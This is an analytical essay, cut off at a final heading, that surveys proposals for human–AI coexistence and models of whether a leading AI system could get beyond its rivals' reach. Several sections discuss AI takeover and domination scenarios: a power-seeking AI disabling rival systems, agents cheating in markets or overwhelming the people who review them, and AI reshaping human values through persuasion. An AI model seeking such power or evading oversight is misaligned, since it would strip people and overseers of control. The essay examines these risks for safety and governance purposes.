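In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" and models it mathematically. Chakraborty thinks obedience, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, is the wrong goal for AI systems that learn and plan, because human orders are often incomplete or conflicting.

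In the model, every person and AI system has a level of resources (the physical layer), trust (the psychological layer) and legitimacy (the social layer). AI systems have a fourth level, for how freely they develop. Contact between a person and an AI system raises the levels of both, by an amount that depends on how well each supplies what the other wants, while conflict lowers them. Governance restrains AI development and discourages steps that are hard to reverse. A separate brake, which grows with the cube of a level, prevents runaway growth. Society moves in whichever direction most increases a total score. Safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development raise the score, and conflict lowers it.

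A simplified version, without the cubic brake, has one person and one AI system. Each receives 1 unit of outside support plus *w* times the other's level, while a brake reduces each level in proportion to its size. If *w* is less than 1, both settle at 1/(1 − *w*), which is 2 when *w* is 0.5 and 5 when *w* is 0.8. If *w* is 1 or more, they never settle, because the brake cannot offset the support they receive. Chakraborty's stability condition extends this to a whole society. If the weakest combined restraint is greater than the strongest mutual benefit, the society has only one resting point and reaches it from any start.

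Chakraborty then simulated a smaller model with just four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

Without governance, AI pulled ahead and human viability collapsed. Excessive governance prevented this but held back AI development and slowed recovery. After a shock to governance, the over-governed society took 85 time units to recover, whereas the moderately governed one recovered from every kind of shock within 7.4.

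The outcome also depended on the starting point. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a lasting state in which neither side gained much. When AI development started at a high level, AI usually came to dominate. These percentages depend on the range of starting points Chakraborty chose, so they aren't probabilities.

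Many of the encouraging results follow from the assumptions. The main model scores each pair by averaging how well the AI supplies what the person wants and how well the person supplies what the AI wants. Suppose people want medical advice, the AI wants electricity, and each supplies the other perfectly, for a score of 1. If the AI then builds its own power stations and wants nothing else from people, the score falls only to one half. The model applies this score to both sides, so in the model an AI that needs nothing from people still benefits from them as much as they benefit from it.

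The total score also never falls, but only because Chakraborty assumes that society always moves to increase it, whereas real companies and governments pursue their own interests. The coexistence index counts AI development as a good thing, which partly explains why excessive governance scores so badly. Someone who cared only about people might judge that case differently. The domination index measures how far AI has pulled ahead of people and governance, so it could be zero even in a society where AI can interfere with people at will.

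Chakraborty presents the simulations as illustrations, not measurements. Their most useful result is probably that a highly developed AI often dominates even in a model where both sides gain from contact. Coexistence also fails in the simulations when the two sides' benefits become too unequal.

Any design based on mutual benefit needs a way to keep the relationship mutual if one partner stops needing the other, as a soybean plant stops needing its nitrogen-fixing bacteria when it gets fertiliser. Chakraborty points out that AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and social legitimacy. But robots could eventually supply the energy and do the maintenance, and permission matters only while people can enforce a refusal.

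### AI that cares about people

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, hope AI would protect people because it cared about them, whether or not it needed them. They argue that humans and AI should shape the values of their shared society together, an approach they call "super co-alignment", because they think people can't simply impose fixed values on a superintelligence.

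Zeng and colleagues' plan has an external and an internal part. Externally, automated tests would look for conflicts between an AI system's values and human ones and explain what had gone wrong, while people kept the final decision. Internally, developers would try to give AI a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy. They model this on mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. Zeng and colleagues want both parts because a system that understands people well could also deceive them better.

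Care is the only answer that would still work if people had nothing left to offer, but nobody knows how to build it into an AI reliably or check that it is there. It may also not be enough. Zeng and colleagues quote Bostrom's comparison of humanity under superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. They reply that people, unlike gorillas, can shape the minds that may overtake them. But humans have empathy, and many are fond of gorillas, and people have still destroyed much of the forest where gorillas live.

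If humans and AI shape values together, an AI that is much better at persuasion could also gradually change what people want until they agree with it. This might look like successful co-alignment from the outside, but it would be hegemony in Gramsci's sense. The human right to make the final decision would offer little protection if the AI had already shaped the decision-makers' views.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, takes a different approach and tries to make people part of an AI's self-interest. An AI can run as many copies, so it may be unclear where its "self" begins and ends. Hendrycks therefore treats identity as a matter of degree. An AI would value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, *w*, after multiplying it by their connectedness to the AI, *c*:

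*S* = sum of (*c* × *w*).

The AI's identity is made up of information, and connectedness depends on how much of that information another person or system also carries. If several carry the same piece, they divide the credit for it.

Suppose an AI's identity consists of 100 equal pieces of information. Ninety are general knowledge that a million other models share, so each holder gets almost no credit for them. The other ten are memories of working with a woman called Maria, which only she and the AI have. Each gets half the credit for these, so Maria's connectedness is 5 out of 100, practically the same as the AI's own. The AI would have about as much reason to care about Maria's wellbeing as about its own. If its owner copied the memories into a million other systems, Maria's score would fall almost to zero. Hendrycks therefore considers privacy and personalisation safety features, and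 thinks it is dangerous for a single model to serve everyone in the same way.

The formula protects Maria less than it seems to. If she and the AI each have a wellbeing of 1, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If Maria dies, the AI becomes the only holder of the ten memories and gets full credit for them, so its connectedness rises to 0.10 and the total stays the same. The AI loses something only if Maria was better off than it was, or if she carried part of its identity that it hadn't stored itself. If the AI recorded everything, she would carry little that it lacked. Hendrycks allows that there may be better ways to measure connectedness, and this example suggests that a better one is necessary.

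Hendrycks compares the hoped-for relationship between humans and AI to the one between coral and the algae it shelters, which supply it with energy. That partnership is conditional, since corals expel their algae when the sea gets too warm, and often die. Hendrycks asks what would hold humans and AI together once AI was the more capable partner, and gives several answers.

One argument is that many different AI systems would become attached to particular people and defend them if humanity were attacked. This would do more for people with a devoted AI than for people without one. The attachment could also be dangerous. An AI devoted to an ordinary person might be harmless, but the same personal loyalty to a general could make a coup easier.

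Hendrycks also expects reputation to matter. An AI that abandoned people when they became weak would give other AI systems reason to suspect it might abandon them too once they became outdated, as every leading model eventually does. Hendrycks admits that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent. Humans trust one another in business even though they treat farm animals badly, and AI systems might draw a similar line between themselves and people.

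The longest-term proposal is a "continuation commons", a shared fund of computing power, archives and medical technology that would preserve existing minds and perhaps restore lost ones. Each generation would support the fund because it might need help later, much as workers pay into a pension system because they expect to grow old. Future communities could refuse help to anyone who had harmed others. But this gives little reason for restraint to an AI that expects to keep upgrading itself and never fall behind.

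### An ecosystem of many minds

The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa starts from the more pessimistic assumption that humanity could not control superintelligence and that the machines would put their own preservation first. Yamakawa's proposed field of research, post-singularity symbiosis, asks how humanity could survive under those conditions. Researchers would study what such machines might want, how people could influence them and how human societies could adapt.

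Yamakawa's agenda includes estimating when humans would stop being useful to AI, whether for their labour or for what their culture could teach it. It also includes more alarming ideas, such as building switches that would disable AI with an electromagnetic pulse, or bluffing about having them. Yamakawa warns that such threats could destroy trust. A bluff would also be hard to keep up against a machine that understood people very well. The research programme is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't yet explain why a superintelligence would keep people around.

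Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* traces the more hopeful "ecosystem scenario" to a 2017 interview with Yamakawa. In this scenario, many kinds of AI systems, people and companies would depend on one another in a network that nobody ruled. Inoue compares it with other possible futures using Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and whether they serve everyone or only themselves. A single superintelligence could be a good king or a tyrant. Several competing ones would probably form an oligarchy, and the ecosystem could become a well-ordered republic or mob rule.

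Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising of these futures, because AI systems would have reason to keep the network stable if its collapse would threaten their goals. The ecosystem could still fail if its members pursued quick gains, exhausted shared resources or passed errors on to one another.

The argument assumes the mutual dependence it needs to explain. AI systems might depend heavily on one another and hardly at all on people, which would give them good reason to keep the network stable but no particular reason to keep people in it. Natural ecosystems often survive the loss of a species. North American forests, for example, survived the extinction in 1914 of the passenger pigeon, once perhaps the continent's most common bird.

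### Small AIs with limits

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford University propose many small AI systems that each look after one community or place. They call such a system a *kami*, after the spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that may belong to a particular river or forest. A river's kami is meant only to keep the river healthy and has no goal of managing the forest.

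The idea draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's relationships and needs rather than universal rules. A community would decide what counts as harm and could correct its AI. Developers would limit each system's resources and give it an expiry date, and it could take on new tasks only with democratic approval. Local systems would agree on rules for dealing with one another. Larger systems would step in only when a problem was too big for a local one.

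Taiwan has tested part of the democratic side of these designs. When false investment advertisements with AI-generated celebrities spread online, the government sent text messages to 200,000 people and invited 447 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, to discuss the problem in groups of about ten. AI systems transcribed and summarised the discussions. The final proposals won more than 85% support, and parliament changed the law within months. This is encouraging evidence that AI can help people govern themselves, but it doesn't show that a powerful AI would stay within limits a community had set.

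This design answers the problem of need by giving a kami neither the resources nor the permission to do without people, so it wouldn't have to need them. In the competition equations, this amounts to holding down AI's ceiling, *L*. Somebody would have to limit the number of systems as well as cap each one, because a thousand systems capped at 1 unit each still add up to 1,000 units.

The plan's supporters acknowledge that a system might gradually expand beyond its original task. Other people might also build AI without any limits. A company could use such an AI to do the work of a hundred local systems at a lower price, and a town with a tight budget might accept the offer. Some problems, such as an epidemic, are too large for a system that guards one river. A larger system that handled them would need stronger limits, and the people enforcing those limits would be further away from the communities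 it affected.

### Many centres of control

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed designs that rely less on local attachment and more on dividing power. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes as its guiding image a patchwork quilt, whose pieces remain different but are held together by stitching. The paper expresses its authors' views, not the company's.

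In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that reasonable people, given enough time and information, would agree on one set of values. They conclude that AI can't align with "human values" as a whole. They propose that different communities adapt their AI systems to their own norms, that the systems learn from continuing feedback, and that users, developers, companies and regulators all have some say over them. This is a version of polycentric governance, an idea they take from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems.

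In this view, some people and some AI systems will always seek power, and the danger is that one of them gets enough to destabilise everything else. Institutions must therefore keep any one part of society from dominating the rest. In case AI becomes powerful enough to manipulate or ignore human feedback, Leibo and colleagues propose that society design decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. Such feedback would be valuable, but this proposal restates the goal without explaining how to reach it.

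Communities might also have less variety than they think if all their systems came from one underlying model, an arrangement Leibo and colleagues allow. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, favours diversity among the underlying models.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers more detailed mechanisms. It suggests that artificial general intelligence might first emerge from a network of limited agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could coordinate the work while a second found company filings, a third extracted the figures and a fourth analysed them. Together they could do something none of them could do alone, and people might not notice when such a network became generally intelligent.

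They propose a controlled market in which agents trade with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether people design them or they arise on their own, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. A sealed market is safer but much less useful, because the agents earn their keep by affecting the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues prefer one with gates that people can monitor, and add four layers of protection:

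- The market's rules would reward safe conduct, link every agent to a legal owner and halt trading when activity rose dangerously fast, as stock exchanges sometimes do.
- Each agent would have to pass safety tests before it could take part.
- Human and automated monitors would look for groups of agents that were becoming unusually capable.
- Outside the market, laws and insurance would deal with harm, and regulators would tax or restrict agents that gained too much computing power.

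An agent might also have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and lose it if caught cheating. Suppose it deposits 1,000 dollars, can gain 300 by cheating, and has a 20% chance of being caught. Its expected loss from cheating is only 200 dollars, so the deposit would have to exceed 1,500 dollars to deter it. Deposits can work against ordinary fraud, but no deposit would deter a group of agents that had a good chance of taking over the whole market.

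These protections require each agent to need the market, its only source of work and computing power, but they don't require AI to need people in general. People can maintain this dependence on purpose more easily than a dependence on human labour, which disappears as machines improve. But it lasts only while the gates work. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check what passes through the gates, since the agents may act far faster than anyone can review.

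They also acknowledge that the market needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the AI network itself could capture it and use the safeguards against others. They want several independent bodies to share oversight, which would make capture harder. But one captured body could still shut down its rivals' business if each body could halt the agents alone, or prevent a halt if all the bodies had to agree.

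## Could the leader pull out of its rivals' reach?

Markets with gates, shared laws and balances of power all need someone strong enough to enforce them. They would fail if one AI system, or the company that owned it, got so far ahead that nobody could make it follow the rules. The leading companies are only a few months apart. Whether a lead of a few months is decisive depends on how fast AI is improving and how long the leader would need to turn better AI into control over everyone else.

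### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the problem as a race against time between two power-seeking AI systems. The first to become capable wants to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second wants to protect itself. Three lengths of time decide the result in their lag-attack-defence model:

- The lag is how much later the second system begins its rise.
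- The attack time is how long a system needs, once it has risen, to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an unprotected rival.
- The defence time is how long it needs to set up protection against such an attack.

Each system also needs some time to rise, *T*, before it can act freely and is able to attack or defend. The first can therefore strike after *T* + attack time, and the second is safe after lag + *T* + defence time. *T* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first system prevails if

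attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag makes the defender's job harder. If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes eight, a rival that starts more than two days after the attacker will lose, even though defence is quicker.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one an average and a margin of uncertainty. They work out two cases, which are easiest to picture in days:

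| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the first system prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

In the first case, the attack is ready on day 6, long before the rival starts preparing a defence. In the second, the rival is safe on day 18, twelve days before the attack could be ready.

The second result is less comforting than it looks, because it assumes a typical error of only three days in the lag and the attack time. If the typical error were ten days, the first system's chance of winning would rise from 0.3% to about 20%. A longer lag would also raise that chance, to 50% at 27 days and to near certainty at 40 days.

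### The assumptions that matter most

The basic model has eight assumptions. There are only two systems, and each knows which is ahead. The leader can only attack, its rival can only defend, and both act as soon as they can. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, they meet only once, and they can't strike a deal. An attack always fails if the rival has completed its defence and always succeeds otherwise.

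Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. Letting either system choose between attack and defence changes little, because the leader still has most to gain from attacking and the other still risks being hit first. Whether the leader attacks automatically matters more. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. But if failure would leave it no worse off than peace, even a tiny chance of victory would be worth taking. Rivals that can credibly threaten serious retaliation are therefore safer, even if they can't be sure of stopping the attack.

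A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack, since an unseen leader might strike while that system was preparing to attack. Additional rivals make attacking less attractive too. A system with a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of defeating them all, if the results are independent, and the rivals might form a coalition first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption that the systems can't bargain. A weaker system could offer the leader money or computing power to leave it alone, but the leader could take what it was offered and attack later from a stronger position. They acknowledge that valuable trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

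The least realistic assumption is probably that defence either works perfectly or fails completely. In computer security, at least, the result depends on how much each side invests. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker finds one at random and the defender repairs one at random, the attack works 99% of the time. If the defender repairs 95, the attack works only 5% of the time. A defender with plenty of AI labour could therefore be much safer than one with a little, whichever side started first.

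Bostrom gives the example of an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project six months ahead of a rival on the same path would reach superintelligence three months before the rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement. This lead makes no difference in the basic model, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it could if the odds depended on the two sides' capabilities.

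### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every six months, a company three months behind the leader is half a doubling behind, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lag is six and a half doublings, so the leader is about 90 times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
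| One year | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| Two weeks | About 90 times |

The leader's advantage can grow even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose two companies both move from six-month doublings to two-week doublings, one three months after the other. In those three months, the leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to 90 times. This is the main reason Cotra thinks today's close race might not stay close. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took five years, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

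Capability has no natural unit, so any doubling time depends on what one measures. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, but its updated figures show much faster growth since 2024. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, estimates a recent doubling time of three to four months for software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and suggests it could now be one or two months. A three-month lead would then mean tasks roughly twice as long if doubling takes three to four months, and three to eight times as long if it takes one or two. But a system that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as good at defeating a rival.

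### Would improvement feed on itself?

Two-week doublings would probably require an intelligence explosion. Whether successive rounds of improvement would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

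Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. The ratio *r* compares how fast efficiency grows with how fast research inputs grow. If a company's efficiency doubles twice in a year while its research inputs double once, *r* is 2. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last if *r* is 2, and twice as long as the last if *r* is 0.5. Progress keeps slowing whenever *r* is below 1. If the first doubling took six months, an *r* of 2 would produce infinitely many doublings within about 20 months, which is impossible, so some other limit would eventually apply.

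Feedback would probably be fairly slow. Training a new model has commonly taken three to six months, so a company with a three-month lead could complete at most one round of improvement before its rival had an equivalent system. Returns also diminish, since developers have to keep multiplying their resources to get the same reduction in a model's errors. New chips and power stations take months or years to build. Today's language models also produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, whereas early writers on the subject often imagined a machine that thought at the speed of a computer chip, with billions of steps a second.

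Some of these limits are loosening. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, so strong models can now arrive a month or two apart. AI systems can also improve the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, without training a new one. Diminishing returns and the shortage of chips are harder to overcome.

Even a very capable leader would need time to turn its advantage into control. Within days, it might break into a rival's computers and sabotage the training of the rival's next model. Making a biological weapon might take weeks or months. Winning elections, or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips, would probably take years. A three-month lead is therefore most dangerous if hacking is enough to cripple a rival, and much less dangerous if the leader needs voters, customers or factories.

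### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about AI's role in its research. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high.

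If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Progress could therefore speed up suddenly when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do.

METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that it was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, at least on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

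The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the drop: the benchmarks may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

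Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own public statements were even less informative. In August it described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of its report.

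Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms. If each used to contribute half of all progress and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra assumes they have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff there have informally reported about 12 times.

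The factor of ten depends heavily on these assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, roughly three to five times as much labour would have been enough at the start. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) made the more cautious estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

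None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. Suppose a company is three months ahead and starts to move at twice the old pace. If its rival doesn't speed up, in half a year the lead grows to nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival speeds up equally, it stays three months behind on the calendar.

OpenAI seems to have sped up. It published figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This is evidence against the idea that only one company is accelerating, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast at everything.

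A burst of progress can also come from a new method that everyone adopts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* identifies an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that these models brought a one-off jump and faster improvement afterwards. Several companies soon had reasoning models, so nobody gained a lasting monopoly.

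### How easily could rivals catch up?

In June 2026 Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only some months behind. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, and the leaders have stronger ones they haven't released.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's recent data on three unreleased models. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. A rival might therefore be three months behind Anthropic's products and further behind its research, or it might have a better unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's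 acceleration is clear only when one counts its internal models.

How easily a follower can catch up depends partly on what produced the lead. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed at about the same time that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than outsiders usually assume. Rivals can copy a good idea, unlike a data centre, as soon as a researcher publishes it or changes jobs. Anthropic removed many of its ideas from METR's report, so it evidently thinks they are worth copying.

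Some of the improvement may be harder to copy because it comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that heard about a secret dataset would still have to steal it or build its own. But the experiment used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and the balance could be different at full scale.

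Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, and automated researchers also need it to run. A company with the same algorithms as a rival but five times as many chips could run five times as many AI researchers, or give each one more computing power for experiments. A leader with more chips could therefore stay ahead even after the ideas behind its lead had leaked.

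A lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, because companies that earn more can buy more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew fourfold a year while the other grew tenfold, the faster one would have 2.5 times the other's revenue after one year and more than 6 times after two. But growth this fast can't last long, and investors or governments can pay for a rival's chips, so revenue is a weaker source of permanent advantage than these growth rates suggest.

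Falling prices help both the leader and its followers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A follower can soon offer, at a low price, what only the leader could offer before. But the leader can also use its savings to run more copies of its best system. At that rate, the same level of performance costs about half as much after three months, so a three-month lead would be a useful advantage but hardly enough to dominate the world.

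### Keeping the strongest models private

A company can extend its lead in practice by not selling its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards, so the selected organisations had a head start of about two months.

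In terms of the lag-attack-defence model, Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. If a bank in the programme needs 60 days to repair its software and criminals get an equivalent model after 90 days, the bank finishes 30 days before they do. A bank outside the programme that starts 60 days later finishes on day 120, 30 days too late. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* makes the general case for giving security professionals the best AI tools. But Anthropic had the model itself throughout and also decided which professionals got access, which gave one company considerable power over everybody else's safety.

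Cotra's fear that a company could overpower nations starts from this need for AI to defend against AI. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and the police might come to need it against intelligent drones. If the leader's system were far better than all the others, a government threatened by that company would have to either trust it or face weapons the government couldn't match.

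The leader could plausibly pull out of its rivals' reach if its lead grows to something like a factor of 90, and less plausibly at 1.4 or 2. A government doesn't need an equally good AI system to cut off a company's electricity or arrest its managers. But it would have to act before the company's AI could protect the company, or before the government depended on the AI too heavily to switch it off. With two-week doublings, officials who debated the danger for three months might miss their chance.

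Cotra's two remedies would affect such a lead differently. If companies had to sell any model they use internally, Anthropic could not have kept its August model private into December. But customers would also need enough chips to use it fully. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own systems with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A law that made a dangerous hacking model available to everyone could also remove the head start Glasswing gave defenders.

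Training models to obey the law rather than the company wouldn't shrink the leader's advantage, but it would make that advantage harder to misuse, provided that internal controls stopped a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. If one company was already far ahead, this would probably do more good than compulsory sales. Cotra wants an outside body to check that companies comply with both measures, and that body would need access to models the public doesn't know about.

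### How to tell when a lead is becoming decisive

The most useful measure would compare the gap between companies' best internal models, in months, with the time it takes capability to double. A stable three-month gap is reassuring when capability doubles every six months, but alarming if the doubling time has fallen to one month and is still falling.

Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have discussed using pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, to decide when companies should slow down. The measure is precise and can help forecast how strong a model will be. But as Kaplan notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore pull far ahead in hacking without this showing up in its pretraining loss. OpenAI's figures also come from its own private code,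 so other companies can't run the same test on their models.

Tests of what finished models can do would be more direct, but they are becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If two models both score 98%, the test can't show whether one is slightly better or ten times as capable.

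Better data on *r* would help show whether an explosion was coming. Davidson wants companies to test new algorithms with the previous year's computing power, because some improvements work much better in larger training runs and could make *r* look too high. In Davidson's invented example, a new model seems about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's methods, but only 2.5 times as efficient when trained with last year's computing power. If research inputs had doubled one and a half times over the year, the first figure would put *r* at about 1.2 and the second at about 0.9, on opposite sides of the threshold. Davidson thinks the real error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

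Anthropic has also promised to treat a doubling of its pace of progress as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. The baseline is the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. A warning that people can recognise only months later would be of little use if capability were doubling every two weeks.

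Other signs might appear earlier. A company might move most of its chips from serving customers to its own research, or keep its best models private for longer. Its AI might take over the last research tasks that people still do, or begin to exploit flaws in rivals' systems faster than the rivals could repair them. This last sign would be the most serious, because even a very small lead could then be enough to put the company out of its rivals' reach.

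Companies have a reason to hide much of this because publishing it could help their competitors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. If the other leading companies did the same, one evaluator could run the same private tests on each company's best internal model and publish only the size of the gap.

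## Would many AI systems act independently?

Even if no company gets too far ahead for others to catch up, having several strong AI systems protects people only if the systems don't all fail together or all take the same side. Buying an army's robots from three suppliers helps if the other two suppliers' robots don't share a flaw found in one supplier's. An AI auditor helps if it notices mistakes that the model it audits would miss. The thought experiment in which each of 20 systems has a 10% chance of being aligned assumes that whether one system is aligned doesn't affect the chances for the others.

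### Counting independent systems

A correlation, *r*, measures how strongly two systems' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one system's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together.

Suppose people average the answers of *N* equally accurate systems. If the systems err independently, the variance of the average (a measure of how far off it tends to be) is 1/*N* of a single system's. If every pair correlates at *r*, the variance is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N* of a single system's. The group is therefore worth

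*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent systems. The correlations below are illustrative.

| Correlation between any two systems | What 20 systems are worth | What 1,000 systems are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 systems to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

The formula describes averages, so it doesn't give the chance that every system fails, which depends on how the failures are linked. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 10% chance of being aligned. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none is aligned is 12%. If a coin toss decides whether all 20 share one outcome or each gets its own independently, any two outcomes correlate at 0.5, and the chance that none is aligned rises to 51%.

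### Do models make the same mistakes?

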